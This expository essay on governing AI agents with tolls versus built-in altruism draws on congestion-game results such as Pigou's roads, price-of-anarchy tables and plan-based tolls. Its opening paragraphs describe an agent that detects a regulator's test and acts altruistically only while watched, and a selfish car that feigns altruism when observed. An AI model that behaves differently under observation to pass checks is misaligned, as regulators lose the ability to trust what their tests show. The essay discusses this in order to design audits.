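A regulator that required altruism would need to check it, and tests can narrow down an agent's weight. On Pigou's roads, an agent with weight α leaves the narrow road once the trip there takes more than 1/(1 + α) hours. An agent that stays when the trip takes 48 minutes has a weight of at most 1/4, and one that leaves when it takes 36 minutes has a weight of at least 2/3. But an agent that recognises the test can behave altruistically until the test ends.

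Little research deals directly with this problem, but *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) studies a related one. A regulator offers people incentives to choose a sustainable alternative and infers each person's type from past choices, but a person may imitate another type. The paper compares what people gain by imitating with what they lose, since an imitator has to make some choices they would otherwise avoid. Similarly, a selfish car that wants to look altruistic has to take the wide road whenever the regulator is watching. If the regulator sees every trip, the car loses as much time by pretending as it would by being altruistic. If the regulator sees one trip in ten and the car can tell which, it loses a tenth as much.

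Random checks would make it harder for selfish drivers to pretend to be altruistic. If a selfish choice saves a driver half an hour and the regulator checks one trip in a hundred, the fine must be worth at least 50 hours of the driver's time to deter it. But an authority that can observe routes and collect fines has most of what it needs to charge a toll.

Audits would be most useful if a few manufacturers made nearly all the agents. A regulator could then inspect the reward each one used in training instead of following millions of trips. But the reward is only indirect evidence of how a car behaves. Akman and colleagues' altruistic cars had the right reward and still chose poor routes. Nobody has tested whether such training lasts when the reward changes.

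### When a few large users share a resource

The results so far assume that each user is too small to affect the traffic alone. If a few large users share resources (for example, when computing jobs run on a set of machines), a marginal-cost toll can do harm in the same way as altruism. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* compares marginal-cost tolls with better-designed ones. The next table gives the price of anarchy for polynomial latencies, with toll payments excluded from the social cost.

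| Degree of latencies | No toll | Marginal-cost toll, or full altruism | Best fixed toll, set road by road | Best varying toll, set road by road | Toll based on the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 | 15 |

The three-player game from the first section shows why a fixed toll can do better than a marginal-cost toll. In the game's bad equilibrium, each player uses three resources and would lose nothing by switching to its two-resource option. Any toll that is the same on every resource and doesn't depend on traffic makes the three-resource option more expensive, so the players switch. A marginal-cost toll adds 2 to the cost of staying but 3 to the cost of switching, because a player who switches joins busier resources. The players, who were indifferent without the toll, now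 strictly prefer to stay in the bad equilibrium.

The figures in the last column are the best that an efficient method can guarantee unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that getting closer to the optimum than these factors is NP-hard, even for a planner who controls every player. The limit therefore applies to any efficiently computed rule for altruistic agents. The paper also gives efficiently computable tolls that reach the same factors. Their guarantees also hold for players who learn by trial and error, which explains the limit. If an efficiently computed toll had a better guarantee, a computer could simulate players learning under it and find a better solution than the theorem allows.

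The limit is much less severe when each user adds little to the delay. With linear latencies ax + b, let q be the largest share of a lone user's delay that the user causes, a/(a + b). The factor is then 1 + q, or 1.1 if q is a tenth. Paccagnan and Gairing note that the factor is close to 1 for the latencies common in models of real roads, including the Sioux Falls network.

### Altruists with a plan

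Altruists do much better when they know where everybody ought to be. Bilò and Vinci, in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (2024), suppose that somebody publishes a plan with a route for each player. A player then weighs its actual delay against the extra delay it would cause the others if they all followed the plan. The price of anarchy with linear latencies and an optimal plan is

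(5 − 2α)/(2 + α),

after conversion to the α scale, compared with (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) for altruists without a plan. At α = 1/2, it is 1.6 instead of 2.8. At α = 1, when players weight their own and others' costs equally, it is 1, so every equilibrium is optimal.

In the two-driver game, the plan is for both drivers to take their direct routes. Suppose both are on the long way, with detours of an hour and a half. Driver 1 is on road p, where driver 2 would be under the plan, so driver 1 counts an hour of harm there even though driver 2 is elsewhere. On its own direct road q, it would count no harm. By switching, driver 1 shortens its trip from 2.5 hours to 2 and also stops counting the hour of harm. Without a plan, driver 1 would stay on the long way.

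The general proof for α = 1 shows that the equilibrium is never worse than the plan, even when the plan is not optimal. Take a resource whose delay equals its number of users, with x users at the equilibrium and y in the plan. The x users' own delays add up to x², and the harm they count adds up to xy, less one for each user whom the plan also assigns to that resource. If each player switched alone to its planned route while the others stayed put, the corresponding total would be y² + xy, less the same number. Nobody gains by switching at an equilibrium, so summing over all resources shows that the total of x² is at most the total of y².

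More concern for others than this is harmful. If players weigh another player's delay 2.5 times as heavily as their own, the price of anarchy returns to 2.5, and it grows without limit as that weight increases further.

Bilò and Vinci show that the same scheme works as a toll on selfish players. On a resource with latency *ax* + *b*, each user pays *a* for every other player whom the plan puts there, so the toll is lower by *a* for a player who follows the plan. This small difference reduces the price of anarchy to 1, from 2 under a similar toll that is the same for everyone. Bilò and Vinci note that unlimited fines for leaving the plan would trivially have the same effect, but their toll needs only modest differences.

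These results assume that the authority returns the payments. If payments count as costs, the price of anarchy is 2. In one example, players and resources form a ring, and each player can use its own resource or the next one. The plan is for all players to use their own. Everyone has a delay of 1 under the plan, and also if all use the next resource. In the second case, however, each player also pays a toll of 1, because the plan assigns its resource to somebody else. A player who moved back would avoid the toll but share a resource, which would raise its delay to 2. Nobody therefore gains by moving, and everyone bears a cost of 2 instead of 1. According to Bilò and Vinci, the bound of 2 is still the first improvement on 2.5 for tolls that count as costs.

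The price of anarchy of 1 does not contradict Paccagnan and Gairing's limit of 2, because Bilò and Vinci prove only that a suitable plan exists. Finding an optimal plan can take impractically long, and a plan within a factor of 2 of the optimum guarantees only a factor of 2. Drawing up the plan also requires knowing every player's options. A company that schedules its own computing jobs has this information, but a city whose drivers use many competing navigation agents may not.

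### Tolls for agents that are already altruistic

An authority that tolls altruistic agents may correct the same problem twice. Suppose full altruists on Pigou's roads also pay the full marginal-cost toll, which is x on the narrow road. If they ignore where the money goes, they perceive a cost of 2x from delay plus x from the toll. In equilibrium 3x = 1, so a third of them take the narrow road and the social cost is 7/9, compared with 3/4 without the toll. If they count the payment as a gain to whoever receives it, the toll cancels out and half of them take the narrow road, which is optimal.

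The optimal toll for partial altruists also depends on how they treat the money. If agents with weight α ignore where the money goes, the optimal toll is 1 − α times the full toll, xℓ′(x). If they count the payment as a gain to others, the full toll feels like only (1 − α)xℓ′(x). Their concern for others adds αxℓ′(x), for a total of xℓ′(x). The full toll is therefore optimal for any mix of weights, as long as all agents value money and time at the same known rate. A developer who expects tolls could have agents treat a toll payment as a transfer rather than a loss.

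In environmental economics, whether altruism lowers the optimal tax depends on the form it takes. Daube and Ulph (2014), in *Moral Behaviour, Altruism and Environmental Policy*, report a 1997 result by Olof Johansson that if people maximise a weighted sum of their own and everybody else's utility, the optimal tax on a harmful good is lower than the standard one, and zero if the weights are equal. Under other forms of altruism that Johansson studied, the optimal tax was equal to the standard one or higher.

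In Daube and Ulph's model, people weigh their self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted as they do. More altruistic people consume less of the harmful good, but the optimal tax is the same as for selfish people. Pigou's road example suggests why. Once the tax has made selfish choices optimal, someone who asks what would happen if everyone did the same finds nothing to improve. Daube and Ulph also note that people who believe their own emissions make no difference will not change their behaviour, however much they care about others, so they also need the full tax.

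### Agents that only serve others

*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) suggests that altruism could make agents harder to govern. It studies agents in a Berge equilibrium, where no player's opponents could give that player a better outcome by changing their choices, even jointly. This produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in the two-driver game, both drivers taking the long way is a Berge equilibrium however long the detours are, because either driver would delay the other by taking the direct road.

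Savva and colleagues ask which decisions a designer can get strategic altruists to make by designing a game. The designer has a rule that says which outcomes are acceptable for each possible set of preferences, and wants the game's equilibria to produce exactly those outcomes. Suppose agents may rank the outcomes in any order, and the rule never accepts an outcome when everyone prefers some other one. Savva and colleagues prove that the designer can then succeed only if the rule always picks the favourite outcome of one fixed agent. With three or more selfish agents, other rules can also work. Every rule that works with strategic altruists also works with selfish agents, but some rules work only with selfish agents, a loss that Savva and colleagues call the altruism tax.

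One of their examples has three agents and outcomes a, b and c. The rule accepts the favourites of agents 2 and 3, which are a and b. With selfish agents, the designer can let agent 1 name one of the other two, who then chooses. With strategic altruists, no game works if agent 1 likes b least and agent 3 likes a least. In the equilibrium that leads to b, the others must be unable to get agent 1 a better outcome while she keeps to her move. She prefers every other outcome to b, so her move alone must force b. By the same reasoning, agent 3's move in the equilibrium that leads to a must force a. If agent 1 makes the move that forces b and agent 3 makes the move that forces a, the outcome would have to be both b and a, which is impossible.

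This result does not apply to the altruism weights of the earlier sections. Agents in a Berge equilibrium give their own interests no weight, and the theorem allows any ranking of outcomes, while road users all want to spend less time on the road. Savva and colleagues report mostly positive results for altruism in people's preferences, including that more altruism can bring the supply of public goods closer to the efficient level. They also find that strategic altruists can do well when preferences are restricted, as in a matching market where everyone's worst outcome is to stay single. For designers of AI agents, the theorem is mainly a reason not to build agents that disregard their own costs, because a charge influences an agent only through those costs.

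### Proposals for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to trade and coordinate faster than people can oversee. They propose auctions to divide resources among agents, and "mission economies" in which agents coordinate around collective goals. The auctions are close to tolls, and the missions are closer to built-in altruism. An auction sets the price without anyone having to calculate it, but somebody still has to decide how much to sell. If an authority auctioned enough places on Pigou's narrow road for half the traffic, selfish drivers would bid up to the value of half an hour for each place, which is the optimal toll.

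*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes charges that make the price of an agent's service reflect its cost to society. One is a fee for adding information to a shared store of data, which would be high for a contribution that is 95 per cent redundant and low for one that adds new, verifiable information. The paper also considers tiny taxes on interactions between agents, but warns that these have risks. It notes that agents with thorough safety checks may be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to careless ones, and it proposes a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more. Altruistic agents have the same handicap, and a certificate could help them too if somebody can verify the weight they give to others' costs.

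Other proposals would tax AI use in general. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists possible taxes on carbon emissions, computation, data centres' electricity, and the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI companies sell to users. A token tax could reduce total use, but it would do little to spread that use over time or between servers, because the tax per token would be the same at busy and quiet hours.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that taxes can also deal with such harms indirectly, by funding a stronger government capacity to regulate rather than by putting a price on the harm. If a government required altruism in AI agents instead of charging tolls, this kind of revenue could pay for the audits.
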